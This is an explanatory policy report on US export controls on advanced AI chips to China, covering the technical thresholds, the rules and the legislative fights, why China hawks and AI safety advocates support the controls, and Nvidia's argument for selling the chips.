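# China hawks and AI safety advocates as allies on chip export controls

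## The chips, the export rules and the annual defence bill

Advanced AI runs on a small family of specialised computer chips, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the best ones to China. The restrictions have been repeatedly contested in Washington since 2025, with China hawks and many AI safety advocates as unlikely allies in support of them. China hawks are the politicians and analysts of either party who treat China as America's chief rival. AI safety advocates are people and organisations that work to reduce catastrophic or large-scale harm from advanced AI, and they worry mainly about the technology rather than the country buying it. Nvidia, the Californian company that sells most of the chips, argues that America stays ahead by selling them. President Trump's administration has both tightened and loosened the controls, and members of Congress have tried several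 times to take away its power to make some of the decisions.

### Why a few chip designs matter so much

A developer trains a large AI model by running an enormous number of simple multiplications and additions, and must run more every time somebody uses the finished model, a stage called inference. Graphics processing units (GPUs) do this work far faster than ordinary processors because they carry out thousands of these calculations at the same time. Developers need them in bulk. Elon Musk's company xAI had about 230,000 in its Colossus data centre in June 2025, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a study from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Chris McGuire estimates in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, that the computing power used for a leading training run has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018.

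Very few companies can supply chips on that scale. Nvidia designs its own and has the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC make them; its chief executive, Jensen Huang, put output for 2025 at four to five million. Google also makes many AI chips, which McGuire estimates have about a third of the total computing power of Nvidia's. But Google and Amazon mostly rent out their chips over the internet rather than sell them, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025). A company that wants to own its hardware therefore usually buys from Nvidia, with AMD as the smaller American alternative.

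China's main contender in AI chips is Huawei. American and allied controls on chipmaking machinery have left its Chinese manufacturers several steps behind TSMC. McGuire calculates that even if Huawei had made twice as many chips in 2025 as the highest public estimate, it would have produced about 5 per cent of Nvidia's total computing power. McGuire favours the controls, and their opponents dispute that Huawei is so weak. The calculation does explain why Washington chose to restrict chips. McGuire argues that China already equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent and electricity, so hardware is the only ingredient of AI that America can withhold.

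### Licences and the controls of 2022 and 2023

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the export controls. It keeps a list of goods with both civilian and military uses, and a company must apply for an export licence, which is government permission to send an item to a given buyer or country, before shipping a listed item to a restricted destination. BIS announces in advance how it will treat applications. It will refuse nearly all of those under a "presumption of denial", but may approve or refuse those under "case-by-case review".

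The buyer's nationality can matter as much as the chips' destination. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gave examples of how the 2023 rules would apply to the H100, then Nvidia's best chip. BIS would probably refuse a licence to send H100s to China or to a Saudi subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba, but a French cloud company's subsidiary in Saudi Arabia would probably get the chips. BIS would decide case by case on exports to a German subsidiary of Tencent, another Chinese company.

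On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed the first broad controls on AI chips for China, along with controls on the machines that make them. The preamble to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) cites China's military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction and high-tech surveillance as the reasons. The 2022 rule covered chips that were fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with neighbouring chips. To avoid the rule, Nvidia slowed the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The Chinese AI company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

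BIS concluded that chips of this kind could train AI models nearly as well as the banned ones, and in October 2023 it rewrote the test. The new test dropped link speed and measured calculating power alone, both in total and per square millimetre of silicon. BIS also extended the licence requirement from China and Macau to 43 more countries, to stop Chinese buyers from going through third parties. Companies headquartered in China were covered too, wherever their data centres were. CSET noted at the time that a Chinese company could still rent the same chips from an American or other foreign cloud provider, and much of the later argument about "remote access" started with this gap.

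### How BIS measures a chip

The 2023 test rests on a number called total processing performance, or TPP. The definition in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) runs:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip can perform per second. Manufacturers count each step as two operations, so the formula doubles MacTOPS to get the speed that a data sheet normally shows. TPP is that speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number the chip handles. Chips run faster on shorter, less precise numbers, and multiplying by the bit length compensates for this. If TPP still differs between number formats, the highest value counts.

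The TPP of Nvidia's H200, for example, is calculated from half the speed listed on its data sheet. Nvidia (2023) lists 3,958 trillion operations per second for 8-bit numbers, with a footnote that reads "With sparsity". Sparsity is a shortcut that lets the chip skip half the multiplications when the data contain enough zeros, which doubles the listed speed. BIS's measure uses the speed without the shortcut, which is 1,979, and multiplying that by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832. The 16-bit figures give the same TPP, because the speed is 1,979 with sparsity and 989.5 without, and 16 times 989.5 is 15,832.

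For the H20, the weaker chip that Nvidia announced for China in November 2023, IFP gives an 8-bit speed of 296 trillion, which makes a TPP of 2,368. The H200 is thus 6.7 times as powerful by this measure. (IFP's own summary has "almost 6x", which its figures do not bear out; McGuire's "over six times" is closer.)

Nvidia gave the H20 a TPP of 2,368 to keep it under the thresholds in the 2023 rule. Under that rule, a data-centre chip needs a full licence for China if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92 points of TPP per square millimetre. Chips in a band below those limits face a lighter procedure, in which the exporter applies at least 25 days before shipping. A chip falls into this band if it has a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20 is 32 points below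 the 2,400 threshold. To keep its density under 3.2 as well, its 2,368 points must be spread over more than 740 square millimetres. Nvidia achieved this by using the H100's large piece of silicon and reducing its performance, according to Tom's Hardware.

The H100 and H200 belong to the Hopper generation of chips, which was followed by Blackwell. The B30A is a Blackwell chip that Nvidia planned for China, reportedly with half the performance of the full version. Trump declined to allow its sale. The table compares all these chips on one scale, with TPP calculated from the speeds that IFP reports.

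| Chip | What it is | TPP | Multiple of the H20 | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Hopper, weakened for China | 2,368 | 1 | 4.0 |
| H200 | Best of the Hopper generation | 15,832 | 6.7 | 4.8 |
| B30A | Half-strength Blackwell, reported design | about 30,000 | about 12.7 | about 4.0 |
| GB200 | Blackwell | 40,000 | 16.9 | 8.0 |
| GB300 | Blackwell, later and faster version | 60,000 | 25.3 | 8.0 |

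The last column shows memory bandwidth, which TPP leaves out. This is the rate at which a chip can move data in and out of its memory, and for inference it usually matters more than raw arithmetic. The H20 has less than a sixth of the H200's calculating power but more than four fifths of its bandwidth. IFP's *The H20 Problem* put it 20 per cent ahead of the banned H100 at inference. When BIS wrote the 2023 rule, inference played a small part in developing leading models. By 2025 developers were using it heavily, both to produce training data and to let models reason at length before answering, so a chip that complied with the rule had become much more useful than BIS had expected.

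TPP can also exaggerate the gap between chip generations. The GB300's 60,000 comes from 4-bit arithmetic, which Hopper chips cannot do. In December 2025, IFP knew of no company that was yet using 4-bit arithmetic to train models at scale. In 8-bit arithmetic, both Blackwell chips perform about 5,000 trillion operations per second. That is about two and a half times the H200's speed, while the table suggests nearly four times for the GB300. A buyer with money can also make up for weaker chips by linking more of them together, so the later disputes concern the number of chips sold as well as their type.

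### The AI Diffusion Rule

On 15 January 2025, shortly before it left office, the Biden administration published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), soon known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It extended the controls from China and a list of other risky destinations to the whole world, because chips could reach China through third countries and Chinese companies could rent them there.

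The rule sorted countries into three tiers, according to the Congressional Research Service. The United States and 18 close partners could buy freely. China, Russia and North Korea were in the bottom tier, under a presumption of denial. Most countries were in the middle tier, which capped the total computing power that could go to each country and had a separate route for data centres that BIS had approved in advance. The rule also restricted the export of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, for the most advanced American systems whose developers keep the weights private.

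Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Anthropic, an AI developer, urged the new Trump administration not to delay, arguing that delay would give China time to smuggle chips through third countries. Nvidia dismissed the thinking behind the rule as "doomer science fiction", a jab at people who fear catastrophe from AI. The administration called the rule "ill-conceived" and withdrew it in May, before the deadline.

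The rule never took effect, but it still figured in the debate over the GAIN AI Act, a bill senators proposed later that year to give American customers first claim on advanced chips. Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* reports that Nvidia warned the bill would bring back similar restrictions. The trade lawyer Thomas Howell made the same argument in CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI*. The comparison was shrewd because the administration had just scrapped the earlier rule.

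### Rules, statutes and the defence bill

Withdrawing the Diffusion Rule did not require a vote in Congress. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acts under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts it from the usual duty to publish a draft and take public comments before a rule takes effect. It can act even faster by telling a single company in a letter that a particular sale now needs a licence. Any president can use this freedom to tighten or loosen controls. The government restricted the H20 in April 2025, told Nvidia in July that it would grant licences after all, and approved the chip for sale in China in August. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, effective on the day of publication.

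A statute is harder to undo because repealing it requires the same steps as passing it. Both chambers of Congress must approve the bill, and either the president must sign it or two thirds of each chamber must override the veto. People who want a control to outlast one president's trade talks therefore want it in law. Even then the executive keeps a good deal of power, since BIS enforces the law and Congress often lets the president waive a requirement.

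Congress has passed a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill, every year for more than six decades, and few members want to be seen voting against the armed forces. Most bills never get a vote, so members attach other measures to the NDAA. The Export Control Reform Act, for example, became law in 2018 as part of the NDAA for fiscal 2019.

A provision can be added to the defence bill at several points. The House and Senate Armed Services Committees each draft a version, and their members can add to it before the committee votes. Members can propose more amendments when the bill goes to the full chamber. There the committee's leaders usually gather those with little opposition into a manager's amendment, a package of agreed changes that the chamber adopts together, so a chip provision can enter the bill without a separate vote.

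Negotiators can remove a provision as quietly as it was added. The House and Senate versions of the bill always differ, so a small group, chiefly the chairs and senior minority members of the two Armed Services Committees, negotiates a single text. Export controls fall under other committees, House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking, and the negotiators normally consult those committees' leaders before keeping anything in that field. Both chambers then vote on the agreed text as a whole, so a member who wanted a provision that was dropped must either accept the loss or vote against the entire defence bill. The White House can threaten a veto, but it often needs only to persuade a few of the negotiators.

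The Senate passed its version of the annual defence bill on 9 October 2025 with the GAIN AI Act included. The House version had nothing comparable, so negotiators had to decide whether to keep the act. According to Transformer, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had already been pressing lawmakers to cut it before the Senate voted. The cycle began again in 2026. By mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was comparing a bill that the full House had passed with one that had cleared only the Senate committee.

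## Why China hawks and AI safety groups want the same controls

*Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*, a Bloomberg report in Transport Topics, described the 2025 contest over the GAIN AI Act as having China hawks and AI safety advocates on one side and Nvidia and its industry allies on the other. Most of the hawks want America to build powerful AI before China does, while many safety advocates think building it quickly is the danger. Both groups think computing power largely decides who leads in AI, and neither wants China to have more of it.

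### Members of the alliance

Most of the alliance's leaders in Congress are Republicans. In the Senate, Jim Banks of Indiana introduced the GAIN AI Act and leads the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress review exports of advanced chips. Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to check where their chips are. Brian Mast of Florida, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced AI OVERWATCH in the House, and Bill Huizenga of Michigan heads the subcommittee that handles export controls. Outside Congress, they have help from the Heritage Foundation, a large conservative think tank; American Compass, a smaller one that focuses on economic policy; and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), which specialises in national security.

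Democrats support the same bills. Representative Bill Foster of Illinois introduced the House version of the Chip Security Act with Huizenga. Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, who is well to the left of her party's centre, joined Banks in November 2026 in urging Congress to pass AI OVERWATCH in the defence bill, after Nvidia's Jensen Huang confirmed a relationship with a suspected Chinese spy (The Straits Times, *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access*, 2026). Even Joe Wilkins, a critic of the controls, counts opposition to chip sales among the few positions that unite the parties (*Wait, Why Exactly Is It So Bad to Sell AI Chips*, 2026).

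The most visible lobbyist on the safety side is Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), whose president, Brad Carson, is a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of a San Francisco research group that in 2023 organised a public statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, a newer advocacy group, said in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that at least a couple of the pending chip measures had as much as a 65 per cent chance of passing.

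Some supporters have commercial motives. Microsoft and Amazon backed the GAIN AI Act, which would have put them ahead of Chinese companies in the queue for chips. Anthropic has long warned about catastrophic risks, but it also competes with Chinese AI developers.

### Why the hawks want controls

The hawks begin with the armed forces. Chips power a race with the Chinese Communist Party, Banks said in Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), and "the winner will determine the future of global military superiority". Cotton has said that keeping the chips from China "isn't about business, it's a national security issue". Mast reasons by analogy with weapons: Congress has reviewed foreign arms sales since 1976, so it should review sales of chips that strengthen foreign armies. The chair of the House Intelligence Committee, Rick Crawford, was blunter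 when he endorsed Mast's bill in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America’s Technological Dominance* (2025): "We must starve China of the compute they need to compete." (Compute is the trade's word for computing power.)

The largest Chinese buyers are civilian companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. The hawks still see a military risk in these sales because of "Military-Civil Fusion", Beijing's policy of turning commercial technology to military use. If the army can call on whatever a civilian company has, selling to civilian companies could still help the army. The policy is real, but it is much harder to establish how much the army gains from a given shipment, and the hawks generally treat the possibility of a gain as enough to justify controls.

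China hawks also make an economic argument. Oren Cass, the founder of American Compass, says that American companies spent a generation handing technology to China in the hope of a lasting place in its market, and that China discarded them once it had its own versions. David Feith, a former National Security Council official writing for the Hudson Institute, says compute will probably decide the AI race. Autumn Dorsey, then an analyst at Heritage, likewise argues in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026) that the country with the most advanced processors trains the best models, and that those models largely determine who controls the rest of the industry.

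Warren shares the military argument and also distrusts the companies selling the chips. At a hearing in June 2026, she cited a New York Times report that nearly every branch of the Chinese military had sought Nvidia's chips. In the same Senate Banking Committee (2026) release, she warned that AI "could further rig our economy". Cass also thinks the companies put their share prices ahead of the country. This distrust is one of the views that the American left and the newer American right share, and it helps explain why Nvidia's lobbying has not split supporters of the controls along party lines.

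### Why safety advocates want them

Safety advocates have their own reasons for supporting the controls, which their lobbying material seldom mentions. The most common reason is related to the size of America's lead. A developer with a long lead can give up some of it to test a new model, and to hold the model back if the tests go badly, but one with a rival close behind has little time for either. If the lead depends on chips, controls on chips give American developers more time for safety.

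The blogger Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that it is inconsistent to oppose safety rules for the sake of the race while supporting chip sales to China. He estimates that America has about ten times China's total computing power. According to Strange Loop Canon's critical reply, *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, he also estimates that safety rules would add at most 1 to 2 per cent to the cost of training a model, while chip export policy could move the American advantage anywhere between 30-fold and 1.7-fold. If safety rules reduced America's effective computing power by 2 per cent, a tenfold lead would become a 9.8-fold lead.

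The arithmetic holds, but two of the assumptions behind it are shaky. First, more computing power does not guarantee much better models. *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (Axios, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, beat leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI on at least one measure. Second, a lead makes room for caution only if whoever holds it wants to be cautious, and a government that sees safety rules as a handicap will use the extra time to develop AI faster.

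A second reason is that chips are the easiest point at which a government can limit or inspect AI development. Advanced chips are physical objects that few companies make and that developers need in bulk, while data and algorithms are information that anybody can copy almost for free. Governing AI through chips is known as compute governance. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical history in The Cairo Review, attributes the October 2022 controls to adherents of this approach.

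The third reason is longer-term. If governments ever agreed to limit the training of dangerous models, each would want proof that the others were complying, and finding out where the chips are would be a start. Engineers and officials could learn how to do this from the location checks in the Chip Security Act. Those checks would fall far short of what a treaty needs, because they would not reveal what a chip is computing, and the bill would not cover chips made in China. A treaty would also have to let Beijing verify chips in the United States, which a hawk who wants to track American chips abroad has no reason to accept.

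Some people want the controls for both safety and dominance. They expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as a person, to arrive soon and suddenly, and to give the first country that has it lasting power over the others. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in 2024 that democracies build such systems together, deny rivals the chips, and then offer authoritarian states a share of the benefits if they became democratic. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how similar ideas spread among Biden's officials.

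People who doubt that AGI is near have less reason to want export controls. David Sacks and his White House colleague Sriram Krishnan both rejected the idea that it was near, and thought America would win by getting the world to run on its technology. Shakeel Hashim, Transformer's editor, conceded in *Donald Trump is making Chinese AI great again* that if Sacks was right about the timing, the economic case for the controls was weak. China hawks can support the controls without expecting AGI, as long as they think AI will matter in war.

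### A deal to slow down

The two sets of reasons support the same policy only while nobody offers China a deal. In September 2026, a former Anthropic researcher's warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade spread widely online. Amodei and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, responded by repeating their calls for the United States to coordinate with China on slowing development, and Altman suggested that President Trump and President Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for it. Emily Forlini (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* that neither government was interested. Trump wrote that the only guardrail America needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". A spokesman for China's foreign ministry dismissed the American discussion as "fear-mongering".

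Republican leaders rejected the idea by citing competition with China. House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent stressed that staying ahead was important, according to Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. Banks's aim of "continued American AI dominance" leads to the same conclusion, since a country that wants to stay ahead has little use for a treaty that sets a common pace.

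Such a deal would also force the allies to decide what the chip controls are for. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, the law professor Peter Salib (2026) argues that Beijing will never accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington must be prepared to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal on the pace of AI development. Robert Wright, who writes about foreign policy and AI, suggests in Nonzero's *The China Chip Rorschach Test* that America offer to relax its chip restrictions to the extent that China helps build a framework for international cooperation. If Wright's plan succeeded, there would be fewer controls, which would be a defeat for Crawford, who wants to deny China compute.

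China hawks and AI safety groups have overlapping reasons for supporting chip controls, and they agree on nearly every measure Congress has considered since 2025. Both want to keep the best chips out of China and catch smugglers. They would disagree about when to lift the controls and what to get in return, but no administration has yet presented them with that choice.

### Letters, explainers and money

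The allies use ordinary Washington methods, most visibly joint letters. On 28 July 2025, two weeks after the government told Nvidia that it would again license the H20 for China, twenty people wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to protest. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) published the letter, which Carson signed first and Cass second. The other signers included Matt Pottinger, who was deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term; two people from FDD; one from the Hudson Institute; and researchers from IFP and the Foundation for American Innovation, another technology think tank.

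The signatories gave four reasons for blocking the H20. The chip was very good at inference, which the newest reasoning systems depend on. It used components and factory capacity that could otherwise go into chips for American buyers. China's army would end up using it. And backing down would weaken export controls in general, because allies would doubt America's resolve and China would ask for more. A China hawk could have made all four arguments, and nothing in the letter concerns accidents, loss of control or any other danger of AI itself, although the first signatory was the president of a safety organisation.

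The letter's first footnote cites IFP's *The H20 Problem*, published that April. Technical explainers like this one provide calculations that congressional offices have no time to do, and the results then appear in letters and speeches. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) had already made the inference argument in April, in its own request to the Commerce Department for limits on the H20.

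ARI and American Compass also wrote to the Senate in September 2025, asking it to keep the GAIN AI Act in the defence bill, according to Chris MacKenzie in *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*. Later that year, shortly after Trump discussed chip sales with Xi, a group of national security experts wrote to congressional leaders urging them to pass the act. In August 2026 American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action, the Heritage Foundation's lobbying arm, asked House Republican leaders to keep three chip bills in the 2027 defence bill. No safety group signed that letter, but ARI had separately endorsed all three bills in July, as ARI's Giovanni Rocco announced.

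The allies also share a vocabulary, mostly because the safety groups have adapted theirs to the hawks'. Carson said of the GAIN AI Act that "it's a badge of honor to put the U.S. first", and, in a statement quoted by Gizmodo, that "every advanced chip sold abroad is a chip the U.S. cannot use". *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, an explainer from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, opens with the quotation from Cotton, compares chips with F-35 fighters, and focuses on smuggling and the Chinese military. It also argues that location checks would let American companies safely export more chips. It is strange for a group worried about the speed of AI to promote that benefit, but the argument makes sense when addressed to a Republican senator.

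China hawks have also taken up ideas from AI safety groups. In an article for Heritage, Dorsey explains how a server can estimate a chip's location from the time a signal takes to reach it, a subject few conservative commentators would have written about in 2022. In a letter on AI policy, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party warned that capable AI could give terrorists step-by-step instructions for making biological weapons, an argument safety researchers had been making for years. The committee added that the danger depended partly on who China might share its models with.

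Most of the documented money comes from one foundation, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. It distributes part of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's fortune and concentrates on global catastrophic risks. According to Transformer, the foundation funded CSET, the RAND Corporation and the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. Transformer discloses that the foundation is also its main funder. RAND received $5.5 million in April 2023 for research on AI risk and $10 million in May for biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend both grants as he chose, according to Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023), which discusses Politico's reporting.

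Matheny is the link between this money and the controls. He had studied existential risk at Oxford, and a WIRED investigation cited by Transformer traced key work on the 2022 controls to him and other officials who had overlapped at CSET and in the White House science office. Safety-minded researchers and security officials were therefore working together before the disputes of 2025. But the money paid for research, staff and fellowships, and Transformer does not trace any of it to Banks, Mast or Heritage.

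### The "doomer" charge

Nvidia used these connections to attack the GAIN AI Act. In September 2025, when the bill was about to reach the Senate floor, The New York Times (2025) reported that the company was portraying the Republican proposal as left-wing paranoia spread by "A.I. doomers". The label alludes to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how philanthropy can do the most good. Some of its followers, including Moskovitz, came to see AI as one of the gravest dangers. If people believed Nvidia's charge, Republicans would seem to have been duped by a movement with Democratic donors. Banks responded on Steve Bannon's podcast by calling his proposal an "America First amendment" and saying he could not see how anybody could oppose it.

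In November 2025 Sacks, who was working in the White House, also claimed that Open Philanthropy had paid for a worldwide publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI, Fortune (2025) reported. He cited a poll in which 83 per cent of Chinese respondents, but only 39 per cent of Americans, thought that AI did more good than harm. The foundation replied that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on managing AI's risks and realising its benefits. The poll shows that Americans are more worried about AI than Chinese people are, but it cannot show that a foundation caused the difference, because the two countries differ in many other ways.

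The attack peaked on 15 January 2026, the day after Trump formally approved H200 sales to China. About a dozen conservative influencers, several with more than a million followers, denounced the AI OVERWATCH Act within hours of each other. Laura Loomer called it "pro-China sabotage disguised as oversight" and named Amodei among its backers. Others blamed Democrats and "their Deep State partners". Sacks reposted one of the messages with the word "Correct". ModelRepublic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, from a group that monitors AI companies, compared the posts and found the same phrases repeatedly. Two posts had the same typo, a lowercase L in place of the capital I in "AI". Some of the accounts had apparently taken part in earlier paid campaigns, but ModelRepublic found no proof that anyone had paid for this one.

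The claims about the bill's authorship were false. Mast had introduced it, and at that point every cosponsor was a Republican. He told Axios that his job was not to be "a yes-man to David Sacks" or to Huang, as quoted in Briefly's *MAGA targets Brian Mast over AI chips regulation*. Six days after the first posts, his committee approved the bill 42 to 2.

Critics accuse effective altruists of opposite positions on China. James Erwin, in *‘Effective Altruists’ Want China To Win The AI Race*, likens them to hippies who would have scrapped America's nuclear weapons to please the Soviets. From the left, Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) accuses them of using their influence in Biden's White House to push a hawkish policy. The second description fits the movement's record on chips much better, though the movement is large enough to include both kinds of people.

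The charge that the hawks are being used has some basis. People who worried about AI itself helped design the controls, and a foundation with the same worries paid for much of the research. But the hawks' reasons don't depend on this. Heritage Action and American Compass asked for the three bills in August 2026 without any safety group joining them, and the bills serve a conservative who wants China's army to have fewer chips, whatever ARI's motives are. The charge failed in Mast's committee but has persisted. In Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026), published in July, Huang was still warning policymakers about "science fiction" fears. The same month, Sacks condemned "bureaucratic controls fueled by hysteria, fear, and companies seeking regulatory capture", though in a wider argument about regulating AI.

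### The dispute among safety advocates

Some of the alliance's sharpest critics share the safety groups' fears. They object that safety advocates who tell Congress that America must beat China strengthen the argument for an AI race, and that this argument harms safety more than any chip control can repair.

Opponents of regulation already use the fear of losing to China against safety measures. When California considered a bill in 2024 to require safety tests of powerful models, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Johnson answered the slowdown proposal two years later in much the same way. When Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel with two Chinese scientists on cooperation in 2026, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Every letter that invokes the race with China makes the next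 such attack a little easier.

The critics also doubt that China is in the race Washington imagines. Transformer reports that China's main AI plan does not mention AGI and focuses on spreading AI through the economy. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the research behind the article, calls the race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could come true if both countries act on it. Talk of a race also weakens natural partners in China. At a 2025 conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that the opening line of Trump's AI plan, about a race for global dominance, had made it very hard to argue for guardrails in China.

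Wright objects to the safety case for chip controls because the dangers that safety advocates fear cross borders. However well America regulates AI, a pandemic that starts with a model in a laxer country will still reach it, so real protection needs international rules. Governments are unlikely to agree on such rules while they are struggling for supremacy. Wright adds that supporters of tough chip controls give vague answers when he asks how America should eventually use its advantage.

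Defenders of the controls reply that cooperation needs leverage. China has no reason to accept a mutual pause while it is doing well in the race, but a good reason if it is losing. On this view, giving up the chip advantage first would be like disarming before arms-control talks. Defenders also argue that the controls did most of their diplomatic damage in 2022, and that relaxing them now would not restore trust. They add that governments routinely keep technology with military uses from their rivals while still dealing with them in other areas.

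The critics answer that a deal takes trust as well as leverage. They say America has other ways to put pressure on China, but the two countries lack trust, and lifting a hostile measure would restore some goodwill, though not all of it. They also doubt that anybody in power means to use the leverage, since Biden did not impose the controls to negotiate a pause and Trump has shown no wish for one.

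Events since 2025 offer some evidence for each side. Trump let China buy the H20 and then the H200, but in September 2026 Beijing still rejected the idea of a slowdown. This is only weak evidence against the hope that looser controls would bring cooperation, because Trump rejected the slowdown too. The controls have not prevented every agreement. According to Efosa Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), the two presidents agreed in November that humans must stay involved in major military decisions made with AI, even as Washington tightened restrictions on Chinese companies. Neither government has explained how this will work.

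The critics have a stronger case about how this looks to Beijing. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that when the three chip bills entered the Senate's defence package in July 2026, a Chinese embassy spokesman told America to stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology. Two months later, Chinese experts quoted by the state-run Global Times said there was no real difference between the Americans who wanted to slow AI down and those who did not, because both wanted to contain China. Amodei was an easy example, since he had asked for both tighter chip controls and a joint slowdown. The leverage argument works only if Washington wants a bargain and Beijing believes the offer, and by December 2026 there was little sign of either.

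## Nvidia's argument that selling chips to China keeps America ahead

Hawks such as Banks and Crawford want to keep advanced chips from China because America is in a race with it. Nvidia agrees about the race but argues for selling China the chips. Its chief executive, Huang (2026), wrote in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, his testimony to the Senate Banking Committee that December, that "America must win the global AI competition." Since the spring of 2025 he has argued that America will win by selling its chips as widely as it can, and that it is likely to lose if it leaves the Chinese market to Huawei. David Sacks made much the same case inside the White House.

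### From software to a world standard

Nvidia's argument starts with CUDA, the software library it has spent about two decades building. Programmers need a large library of ready-made routines like this to get good performance from a GPU. CUDA works only on Nvidia's chips, so developers who rely on it must adapt or rewrite a good deal of code before switching to another supplier.

In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls* (2025), recorded that May, Huang described how every Nvidia chip in use gives developers another reason to write for Nvidia's system. Their programs make the system more useful, so Nvidia sells more chips, which attracts more developers. Huang said that China has half of the world's AI developers and that it made "absolutely no sense" for America to stay out. That overstates China's share, because his figure was for Chinese AI researchers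 everywhere, and he noted that many of them work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Huang expects developers in China to move to Huawei's chips if they cannot buy American ones. Huawei would then earn the money Nvidia would have earned, and its new customers would write the software its chips lack. With a large home market, Huawei could offer other countries a complete package of chips, software and Chinese AI models.

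Huang cites 5G mobile networks as a precedent. In CSIS's *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025), a public conversation that December, he said people had thought policy would isolate Huawei in China. A billion phone users there gave the company scale, and it then equipped countries in the Belt and Road, Beijing's programme of building infrastructure overseas. Countries that build their services on one supplier's equipment find it hard to switch, so the first supplier tends to stay.

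Nvidia's last argument is that foreign sales pay for the research that keeps it ahead. Huang told Stratechery that the Chinese market was worth about $50 billion a year. When the government restricted the H20 in April 2025, he said, Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion and gave up $15 billion in sales, on which it would have paid perhaps $3 billion in tax. At the CSIS event he added that a richer technology industry makes a richer country, which can afford "the mightiest military on the planet".

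Huang has not always sounded sure of America's lead. In November 2025 he said, "China is going to win the AI race." Pottinger (2026), the former deputy national security adviser who had signed the letter against H20 sales, quoted the remark to Congress as an example of the view that America may as well sell because China is catching up anyway. In December, Huang told his CSIS audience that the headline had left out his qualifications. He then compared the two countries on each layer of what he called AI's "five-layer cake". He said China has twice America's energy and builds data centres much faster, but America is "generations ahead" in chips. He put America's best models about six months ahead, but said China is well ahead in open models, which anybody can download and adapt. In the top layer, applications, he worried that Americans' distrust of AI would slow its use.

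### The White House version

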